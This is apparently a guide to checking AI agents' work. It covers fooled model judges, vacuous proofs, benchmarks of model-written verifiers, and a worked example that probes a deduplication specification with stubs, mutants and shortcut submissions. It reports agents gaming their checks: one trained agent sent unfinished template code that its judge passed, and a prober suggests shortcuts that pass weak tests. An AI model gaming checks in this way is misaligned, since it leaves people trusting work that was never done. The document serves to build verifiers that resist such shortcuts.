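Newer judges have made mistakes on tasks closer to everyday work. In the WebArena task about the airport, an agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8. The judge accepted this, although the total is 53 minutes and the correct answer is 63. Froger and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they trained an agent with their verifier as the reward. The agent learned to send the user a message full of unfinished template code and no answer, and the judge inside the verifier passed it. They added a general check on the style of messages, which stopped the problem in later training. A fluent report on the wrong subject would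 presumably pass a style check, so catching it requires a criterion about content.

The 450 labelled runs give a better idea of how often a judge is fooled. Froger and colleagues compared their verifier with a simpler one, in which a language model reads all the agent's actions and all the criteria at once and gives a verdict. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Verifier | Agreement with the human labels | Share of passes that were right | Share of successful runs passed |
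|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Exact checks, with the model judging only free text | 98% | 99% | 95% |

The top row implies that about 31% of the runs were successful and that the judge passed about a third of the failed ones. Someone who relied on the judge would have accepted nearly as many failures as successes. Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the combined verifier left agreement at 96%, so the division of work between program and judge seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. All three models are old, and a current model might do better on its own. But dividing the work takes little effort, and it also works for reports, where a program can check that the figures match the data and the judge can assess the explanation.

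Zhang and colleagues took a judge from a more recent benchmark, MCP-Atlas, and tested it directly. MCP-Atlas has agents answer questions with the help of outside tools, and one model judge compares each answer with a list of factual claims. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off. On 500 tasks, it made these errors:

| Submission | Correct verdict | Tasks where the judge got it wrong |
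|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Every claim fulfilled | 25 |
| The same answer, scored twice | The same verdict both times | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | Accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | Accept | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | Reject | 40 |

The last row is a mild version of the report with invented findings, and it passed on 40 tasks. But the judge rejected a correct paraphrase or a number within the tolerance more often than it accepted a number outside it, so testing it only on bad reports would have missed most of its errors. Comparing two numbers is better done by a program, which would have given the right verdict every time in the last two rows.

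The 72 changed verdicts mean that scoring a probe submission once can miss a weakness. Zhang and colleagues had set the judge's temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible, but its verdict still changed on about one task in seven. If the judge rejects the empty report once, it may accept it the next time. Scoring each probe submission three or four times takes little extra work, and a submission that passes even once has exposed a weakness.

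Under the checklist, anyone who uses a judge should have evidence of its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and should design it to resist submissions written to fool it. For a single report, a delegator can get some of that evidence by marking five or six short samples and comparing the marks with the judge's. All the measurements above are for short answers and messages. A judge has more chances to miss an invented finding in a long report, so error rates for reports could well be higher.

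### A formal specification checked by proof

A proof checker isn't affected by fatigue or fluent prose, but a solution can satisfy the specification without doing the intended work, as the empty list did in the vericoding sorting task.

Hardware engineers encountered the problem in the 1990s with *model checking*, in which a program explores every state a design can reach and reports whether a stated property always holds. For example, the property "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement" holds if a wiring mistake prevents all requests, because there is nothing to acknowledge. An engineer who sees the pass may conclude that acknowledgements work.

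Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), called this a vacuous pass and described how to detect it. A property passes vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result. To test the acknowledgement, replace it with something impossible and check the property again:

1. Original: every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement.
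2. Altered: every request is eventually followed by something that can never happen.

If the altered property also holds, no request ever occurred, and the original pass is not evidence about acknowledgements. If the altered property fails, at least one request occurred, so the original check was a real test. Beer and colleagues also had the checker show the engineer an example of a non-trivial pass, such as a run with a request and its acknowledgement. From their experience at IBM, they reported that about 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

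The same trick, replacing part of a criterion with something impossible, also works for criteria in plain language. A file with no invoices satisfies "every invoice over 1,000 has an approval note", and it also satisfies "every invoice over 1,000 was approved on 31 February". If a submission passes the impossible version, the original criterion tested nothing in that submission, and the specification needs another criterion, such as "the file contains all 212 invoices".

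A vacuity check tests one specification together with one program. It exposes the empty list, but it finds nothing when the program is correct, even if the specification is weak. *IronSpec*, which Goldweber, Yu and colleagues presented in 2024, mutates the specification instead of the program. Given a program already proved to meet its specification, it looks for a stricter version that the program also satisfies. If there is one, the program does something that the original specification doesn't require, and another program could leave it out and still pass.

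The earlier specification for the largest number in a list required only that the result be no smaller than any element. A stricter version adds that the result must be in the list. A correct program satisfies both, so IronSpec would flag the original. Not every flag indicates an error. A sorting program may happen to keep equal items in their original order though nobody asked for it, and adding that to the specification would reject other good programs. IronSpec also includes simpler sanity checks and small proofs about particular examples. Goldweber and colleagues tried it on 14 specifications and found ten errors in the six that belonged to real verified systems.

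IronSpec's mutation step needs a working program, but the proofs about examples don't. For the largest-number task, the author writes down that 5 is a right answer for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and that 4 and 100 are wrong ones, then checks which answers the specification accepts. It accepts 5 and rejects 4, but it is too weak because it also accepts 100. Researchers now also use both kinds of example to evaluate specifications written by language models. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such projects, nl2postcond and CodeSpecBench, which run each generated specification on valid and faulty behaviour.

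### Can a model write the verifier?

Having a model write and probe criteria would save time, and VerifierBench measures how well this works. For each of 222 tasks from existing benchmarks, an agent receives the instruction and environment that it would get for doing the task, and writes a program that returns pass or fail. Yin and colleagues then run the program on submissions the agent has never seen. Across all tasks, the 4,993 submissions consist of the reference solutions, 1,344 other correct solutions, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attempts to pass the check without doing the work.

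Before using those submissions, they replayed each one against its benchmark's original verifier and settled any disagreement by reading the task. They confirmed that the submissions would expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. They also mutated the original verifiers in 1,410 ways and kept a task only if its submissions exposed every mutation. Of 267 tasks, 45 failed this screening, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. For 35 of those, the software that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

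The score combines two shares:

score = (correct submissions accepted, %) + (wrong submissions rejected, %) − 100

A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. Nineteen models ran in the same agent program and scored between 10.6 and 62.1. Some of the results were:

| Model that wrote the verifiers | Correct submissions accepted | Wrong submissions rejected | Score |
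|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models rejected bad work more reliably than they accepted good work. On tasks graded by checking a database or similar state, the average model's verifiers accepted only 27.7% of correct submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers for those tasks accepted none of the attempts to cheat, but they also accepted only 23% of correct submissions.

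In detailed records for nine of the models, 88–96% of these false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every submission for their task, good and bad. Running a verifier on a single correct submission exposes this fault. In a separate set of runs, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers rejected everything. If the share was similar in the main experiment, its remaining verifiers must have accepted nearly all correct submissions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones. This rough estimate combines two sets of runs, but it suggests that a model's verifiers are much better than their average score once those that reject everything are removed.

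The agents often tested their verifiers while writing them. Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty verifiers closely to find out why testing hadn't helped. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that its own mistaken rule allowed. For example, one verifier for a repair to a plotting library forbade changes to a folder that the task allowed the agent to change, but all the trial repairs were in other folders. In the other eight cases, the agent never got any correct solution to pass and handed in the verifier anyway. One of these, for a shop task involving three office items, identified office items from a list of words that didn't include "headphones", so it counted two items and rejected all nine correct submissions.

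Giving GPT-6 Astra more time to think made little difference. A higher reasoning setting raised the score by 0.5 points in one agent program and lowered it by 1.3 in another. This may be partly because the agents could run code in the task's environment only 20 times. At the higher setting, many more of them used all 20 runs on exploring and had none left to check the finished verifier.

Veritas is an attempt to do better by changing what surrounds the model. It adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

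- A statement of the evidence the verifier will receive, such as the conversation and the database before and after. If the database can settle a question, the database decides, whatever the agent said in the conversation.
- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airlines, for requirements that a task leaves unstated.
- Nine short principles, among them that a submission that does nothing must fail, that a correct one in an unexpected form must pass, and that each check should be as loose as possible while still telling right from wrong.

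The agent gets one chance to repair the finished verifier if it crashes or accepts a submission known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state.

Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of the official verifiers, on submissions and tasks they had screened first. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. If both verifiers pass half of the submissions and they agree on 90%, then p_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.8. A missing verdict counts as a wrong one. With the same model, GLM-5.2, in every agent program, the results were:

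| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven other agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Each lead is small. When Zhang and colleagues ran one of the other programs twice on τ²-bench, its two results differed by 0.083, more than any lead in the table. Veritas led on all four benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to luck. It also beat the vendor's own program with two of three other model families, but OpenAI's program did better with GPT-5.6 Sol.

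The principles were the most important addition on τ²-bench. Without them, κ fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 of the same agent with no additions. An agent that had more information about the evidence and the rules wrote more checks, and the extra checks rejected correct work. The library mattered too, but its 77 airline rules come from other tasks in the same benchmark, a closer match than most people could arrange. A delegator has a better source, the actual company policy, which these agents didn't see.

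In one task, an agent had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from sensor signals. The environment came with a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. The ordinary agent's verifier fed the program signals from an undamaged plate and checked that the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas verifier used a better check. It simulated damage at three chosen points and required each answer to be within 3 cm of the damage. The centre was 5.7 cm from all three points, so the placeholder failed. Because the verifier placed the damage itself, it could check the answers without solving the task.

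Veritas's verifiers for Terminal-Bench accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected the do-nothing submission on 97% of the tasks, so that probe alone would have made them look nearly perfect. When the benchmarks' official verifiers err, they mostly accept wrong work. This makes the comparison slightly less reliable, because a generated verifier's κ falls when it is rightly stricter than the official one. Both papers find that generated verifiers are too strict, but they share three authors, so the findings aren't fully independent.

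When a model has written the criteria, the first thing to try is therefore a correct submission, and then another correct one that does the job differently. Yin and colleagues also suggest tracing each condition in the verifier back to the instruction, the tools or the rules of the environment, and testing it with a solution that varies something the task leaves open. They haven't measured how much this helps, but in the office-items task, tracing that word list would have shown that the model had made it up.

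## What do the probes find in one small specification?

Suppose a company keeps a list of records, each with an email address and a date, and some customers appear more than once. The company asks an agent to write a function that takes the list and returns one record per address, ignoring letter case and keeping the latest. Dates are whole numbers, with larger numbers for later dates. The author of the task has two short lists to test the function with.

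| List | Records | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| X | (a@x,1), (a@x,2), (b@x,1) | (a@x,2), (b@x,1) |
| Y | (A@x,2), (a@x,1), (b@x,1) | (A@x,2), (b@x,1) |

### Drafts 1 to 3: nothing, then a stub

Draft 1's only criterion is that the program's existing tests still pass. The unchanged program passes them, so an agent that does nothing passes too. The criterion is worth keeping because it catches damage to the rest of the program, but it doesn't test the new function.

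Draft 2 adds two conditions on X: no two results share an address, and every result comes from the input. Doing nothing now fails, because the tests call a function that doesn't exist. A stub that returns an empty list passes, since it has no repeated addresses and no invented records.

Both conditions restrict what the result may contain, but neither requires it to contain anything. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, show the same gap in a formal specification for a program that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification required only that every returned element be in both lists. The repair is to also require that every element in both lists be in the result.

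Tests that only check whether a result is well formed are weak for the same reason. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, planted eight bugs in a small program that stores values under keys. Tests that checked only whether the stored data was in a valid form missed five of them, and a program that always returned an empty store would have passed them all.

Draft 3 adds that X must give exactly two results. The stub returns none and fails. A stub that returns the first two records also fails, because both belong to a@x.

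### Five mutants of a correct solution

Mutation testing needs a correct program to damage, so the author writes a reference solution. It goes through the list and keeps a table with one record per lower-cased address, replacing the stored record when it finds one with a later date. It then returns the table's records. The author makes five changes to this solution, one at a time, and runs each version against draft 3.

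| Change to the reference solution | Result on X | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Later" becomes "earlier", so it keeps the earliest record | (a@x,1), (b@x,1) | Survives |
| It no longer lower-cases the addresses | (a@x,2), (b@x,1) | Survives |
| It returns the input without removing duplicates | All three records | Rejected |
| It leaves out the last address in the table | (a@x,2) | Rejected |
| "Later than" becomes "at least as late as", so the last of two equal dates wins | (a@x,2), (b@x,1) | Survives |

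The first survivor shows that no criterion checks the dates. The version that compares addresses case-sensitively survives because X has no capital letters, so the fault doesn't affect it. *Teralizer* (2025) gives a smaller example of the same problem. A test that the absolute value of 0 is 0 can't detect a change in the program's condition from "x is at least 0" to "x equals 0", because 0 satisfies both. Any positive number would reveal the fault.

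X contains no ties, so the author has to look for an input on which the equal-dates mutant and the reference solution differ. *DafnyCert* (2026) includes this step for every surviving mutant. The list (a@x,1), (A@x,1) is enough, because the reference solution returns the first record and the mutant returns the second.

The mutant therefore isn't strictly equivalent, because its behaviour differs. But the instruction doesn't cover ties, so neither answer is wrong. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) excludes such mutants from the score, along with the truly equivalent ones, because the difference is irrelevant to the property under test. If we exclude the equal-dates mutant too, draft 3 rejects two of the four remaining mutants, a score of 50%.

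### Draft 4: a full score and another shortcut

Before repairing the criteria, the author gives draft 3 to a prober and asks for the easiest submission that passes. The prober suggests a one-line shortcut, "drop the first record", which never compares two addresses. On X, this leaves (a@x,2) and (b@x,1), which happens to be the correct answer, so the shortcut passes.

Closing the gaps that the mutants revealed might not have closed this one. Suppose the author had required the exact correct result on X and added a test that the list (A@x,1), (a@x,2) gives only (a@x,2). Each of the four mutants would fail at least one of these tests, but "drop the first record" would pass both, because the first record is the only one that should be removed from each list.

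List Y is better because it puts the latest record first. Draft 4 adds that on Y the result must be exactly (A@x,2) and (b@x,1), in any order. The mutant that keeps the earliest record fails because it returns (a@x,1) and (b@x,1), and the case-sensitive mutant fails because it returns all three records. The score is now four out of four. "Drop the first record" also fails, since it removes (A@x,2).

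The author asks the prober again, and it suggests "take every second record, starting with the first". On Y, that gives (A@x,2) and (b@x,1), as required. On X, it gives (a@x,1) and (b@x,1). The date for a@x is wrong, but the criteria on X check only that there are two results, that their addresses differ and that they come from the input. The shortcut therefore passes draft 4, even though that draft has a perfect mutation score.

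Requiring the exact result on X would stop it. The prober could then offer "the later of the first two records, plus the third", which is correct on both lists but useless on any other. Some simple rule about positions will nearly always fit two fixed lists of three records each.

*DafnyCert* reports a similar limit for formal specifications, which can be incomplete even when no ordinary mutant survives. Two of its researchers read such specifications, looked for behaviour still left open, and designed nine new kinds of mutant to expose it. Some of these change a collection's contents or order.

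### Draft 5: random lists

Draft 5 compares the function with the reference solution on 200 random lists, ignoring the order of the results. How well this works depends on how the author generates the lists. Suppose each list has six records with different dates in random order, and each record has one of four addresses, written in either capital or small letters.

"Take every second record" returns three records from such a list. It is correct only if three things hold:

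- The three records it takes have different addresses, which has probability 3/4 × 2/4 = 3/8.
- The three records it skips all belong to those addresses, which has probability (3/4)³ = 27/64.
- Each record it takes is the latest for its address, which has probability 1/6, averaged over the ways the skipped records can fall.

Multiplying these gives about 2.6%. One random list rejects the shortcut 97% of the time, and it has no realistic chance of passing 200.

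The author drew addresses from a pool of four, so every list of six records must contain a repeat. With a pool of a million, the random comparison would have been almost worthless. Six records form 15 pairs, so the chance of a repeated address would be about 15 in a million for one list and about 0.3% across 200 lists. A function that returned its input unchanged would therefore pass about 99.7% of the time.

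Hughes had the same problem with his stored keys. A randomly chosen key was already in the store in only 21% of his tests. Drawing keys from a smaller range raised this to 55%. An author can check for this problem by counting how many of the 200 lists contain an address in both spellings.

Comparison with a simple reference also found the planted bugs quickly. Hughes found that it took an average of 5.8 random tests to produce a failure, versus 56 for checks that relate two calls and 77 for checks on the result of a single call. These averages leave out one bug that corrupted the test data. One reason for the difference is that a comparison covers the whole result, while his other checks often covered a single random key and could run the faulty code many times without detecting the bug. Hughes tested one small program, so the exact ratios won't carry over to other tasks.

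Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, found that 76% of the faults that random tests detected showed up within the first 20 inputs. Testing 200 lists helps catch rarer faults. If a fault shows on 1% of lists, the chance of missing it is 82% with 20 lists and 13% with 200. Running the extra 180 takes a fraction of a second.

Random tests don't always add much to good hand-written ones. In a study of four program modules, *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) found that random tests rejected only 3 of 366 mutants that the existing tests had missed. The email example is similar in one respect, because the mutation score was already at its maximum in draft 4 and draft 5 can't raise it. Draft 5 does help against shortcuts that fit the fixed lists, which the score doesn't measure.

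Here are all the submissions with their verdicts. "Pass" is the wrong verdict for every row except the last two.

| Submission | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Draft 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged program | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Stub that returns an empty list | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Returns the input | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Leaves out the last address | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
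| Keeps the earliest record | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Compares case-sensitively | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Drops the first record | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Takes every second record | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Last of two equal dates wins | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The probes overlap a little. Both the stub and the mutant that leaves out the last address pass draft 2 because it sets no minimum number of results. But only the mutants revealed that draft 3, which rejects the unchanged program and the stub, still ignores dates and letter case. Neither of the prober's shortcuts would have revealed the problem with letter case, and no mutant resembled a rule about positions.

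### What the author has to decide

The equal-dates mutant raised the question of which record to keep when two have the same date, and testing can't settle it. With only an email address and a date in each record, the choice affects only how the address is spelled, and the author may not care. But if the real records also hold a phone number, the choice determines which number the company keeps.

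The question matters for draft 5 even if the author doesn't care about the answer. If dates could repeat within a random list, some of the 200 lists would almost certainly contain a tie between two spellings. The reference solution keeps the first tied record, so the comparison would reject a correct function that keeps the last. Using six different dates in each list prevents this.

Another way is to replace the comparison with three conditions on each random list:

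1. No two results share an address, ignoring case.
2. Every result is a record from the input.
3. For every input record, there is a result with the same address and a date at least as late.

Together these conditions fully define the right answer, except in a tie, when either record passes. The third condition, the converse missing from draft 2, rejects the empty list. With these conditions, the final check doesn't need a reference solution, which is useful when the real function is harder to write than to check.

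Draft 4 can also reject correct work. Many programmers would lower-case every address first and return (a@x,2) for list Y. Draft 4 accepts only (A@x,2), although the instruction doesn't require records to be returned unchanged. List X didn't reveal this problem because its addresses are already lower-case. The criterion is too strict if the company accepts lower-cased addresses; otherwise, the instruction needs to state that records must be returned unchanged.

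Requiring a fixed order would have been a similar mistake. The reference solution lists addresses in the order they first appear, but a correct function might sort them by date. Similarly, one of Hughes's tests failed because inserting two keys in different orders produced stores with the same contents but different internal layouts. He changed the test to compare contents.

The author can settle all three matters by adding two sentences to the instruction: "Return the records unchanged, in any order. If an address has two records with the same latest date, return either."

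The author can also shorten the criteria. Zhang and colleagues test some verifiers by deleting one check at a time and requiring that some submission expose the deletion. In draft 5, the author can delete every separate criterion on X and Y, add the two lists to the random ones, and still reject all the wrong submissions in the table. Deleting "the existing tests still pass" has no effect on the table either, but only because none of those submissions damages the rest of the program. To test that criterion, the author needs a submission that does cause such damage, such as a correct function plus a broken line elsewhere.

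### Order of work and effort

The quickest probes come first because the gaps they find would otherwise show up again in the later ones. An author who started with mutants on draft 2 would have had three real faults to read, one of which comes from the gap the stub reveals in a few seconds. The times below are estimates for a task of this size, not measurements.

| Step | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Run the criteria on the unchanged program and on a correct solution, if there is one | 2 minutes |
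| Try a stub and a constant answer | 3 minutes |
| Write a reference solution, make about five mutants and read the survivors | 20 minutes |
| Ask a prober for several shortcuts that rely on different criteria | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Repair the criteria, then rerun every saved submission and two different correct solutions | 5 minutes per round |

Reading surviving mutants takes attention, so it helps to keep their number small. Amaral and colleagues read 284 of them by hand and found five weak specifications in real projects. For a small function, five mutants that imitate plausible mistakes are enough.

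The whole sequence takes about 45 minutes, longer than many programmers would need to write the function. For a one-off job like this, whose result someone can read in full and easily undo, it is enough to try the unchanged program and a stub and ask a prober one question. That takes about ten minutes, or less if the prober only has to read the criteria.

A rough way to decide how far to go is to compare the time t spent on probing with the loss it might prevent:

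t < p × L

Here p is the chance that the probe prevents a wrong acceptance, and L is the time that a wrong acceptance would waste. In the audit of ordinary benchmark runs described earlier, about 5% of the passing runs had used a shortcut. If p is 5%, an hour of probing is worthwhile when a wrong acceptance would waste more than 20 hours, and three minutes of probing is worthwhile when it would waste more than one hour. The true p depends on the task and on how many gaps the probe can find, so the formula is precise enough to distinguish cases that justify ten minutes of probing from those that justify two hours, but not much more precise than that.

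For a high-stakes task, such as a program that other people will build on or a specification that many runs will reuse, the specification's author should carry out every step, let the prober read the verifier, and try a second prober from a different developer. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the effort involved. In its tasks, an agent builds a whole software project from a written description, and the first 11 tasks have between 80 and 507 hidden tests each. In every round of validation, an agent solved the task, and the tests then had to reject broken versions of its solution, an empty or hollow project, and a version that used a forbidden shortcut. People also spent one to two hours inspecting each task.

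### When to stop

Yang and colleagues repeated the rounds until a round found no defects. The 11 tasks took 28 rounds, between one and four each, and only one task had no defects in its first round. An author who stops after a single repair will therefore often miss other defects. In one case, the test suite accepted a program that broke a rule stated in the description, because no test checked that rule.

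The search also needs a limit before a round can count as clean, since a prober can always try again. The author can stop after three failed attempts in a row, the limit Zhong and colleagues set in their repair loop.

Probing can stop before the specification rejects every wrong program. Draft 5 would still accept a function that works on six records and fails on a thousand, but an agent would save no work by writing such a function. If long lists matter, the author can add a few to the comparison. Storing the answers to the 200 lists would take more work than removing the duplicates, and the stored answers would fail if the author generated new lists for each run.

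The author can stop when, in one full round on the final wording, every saved wrong submission fails, two different correct solutions pass, and the prober's best remaining idea takes about as much work as the task. If each new criterion starts rejecting correct work, or the criteria are taking longer to write than the result would take to read, it is better to stop earlier and read the result.
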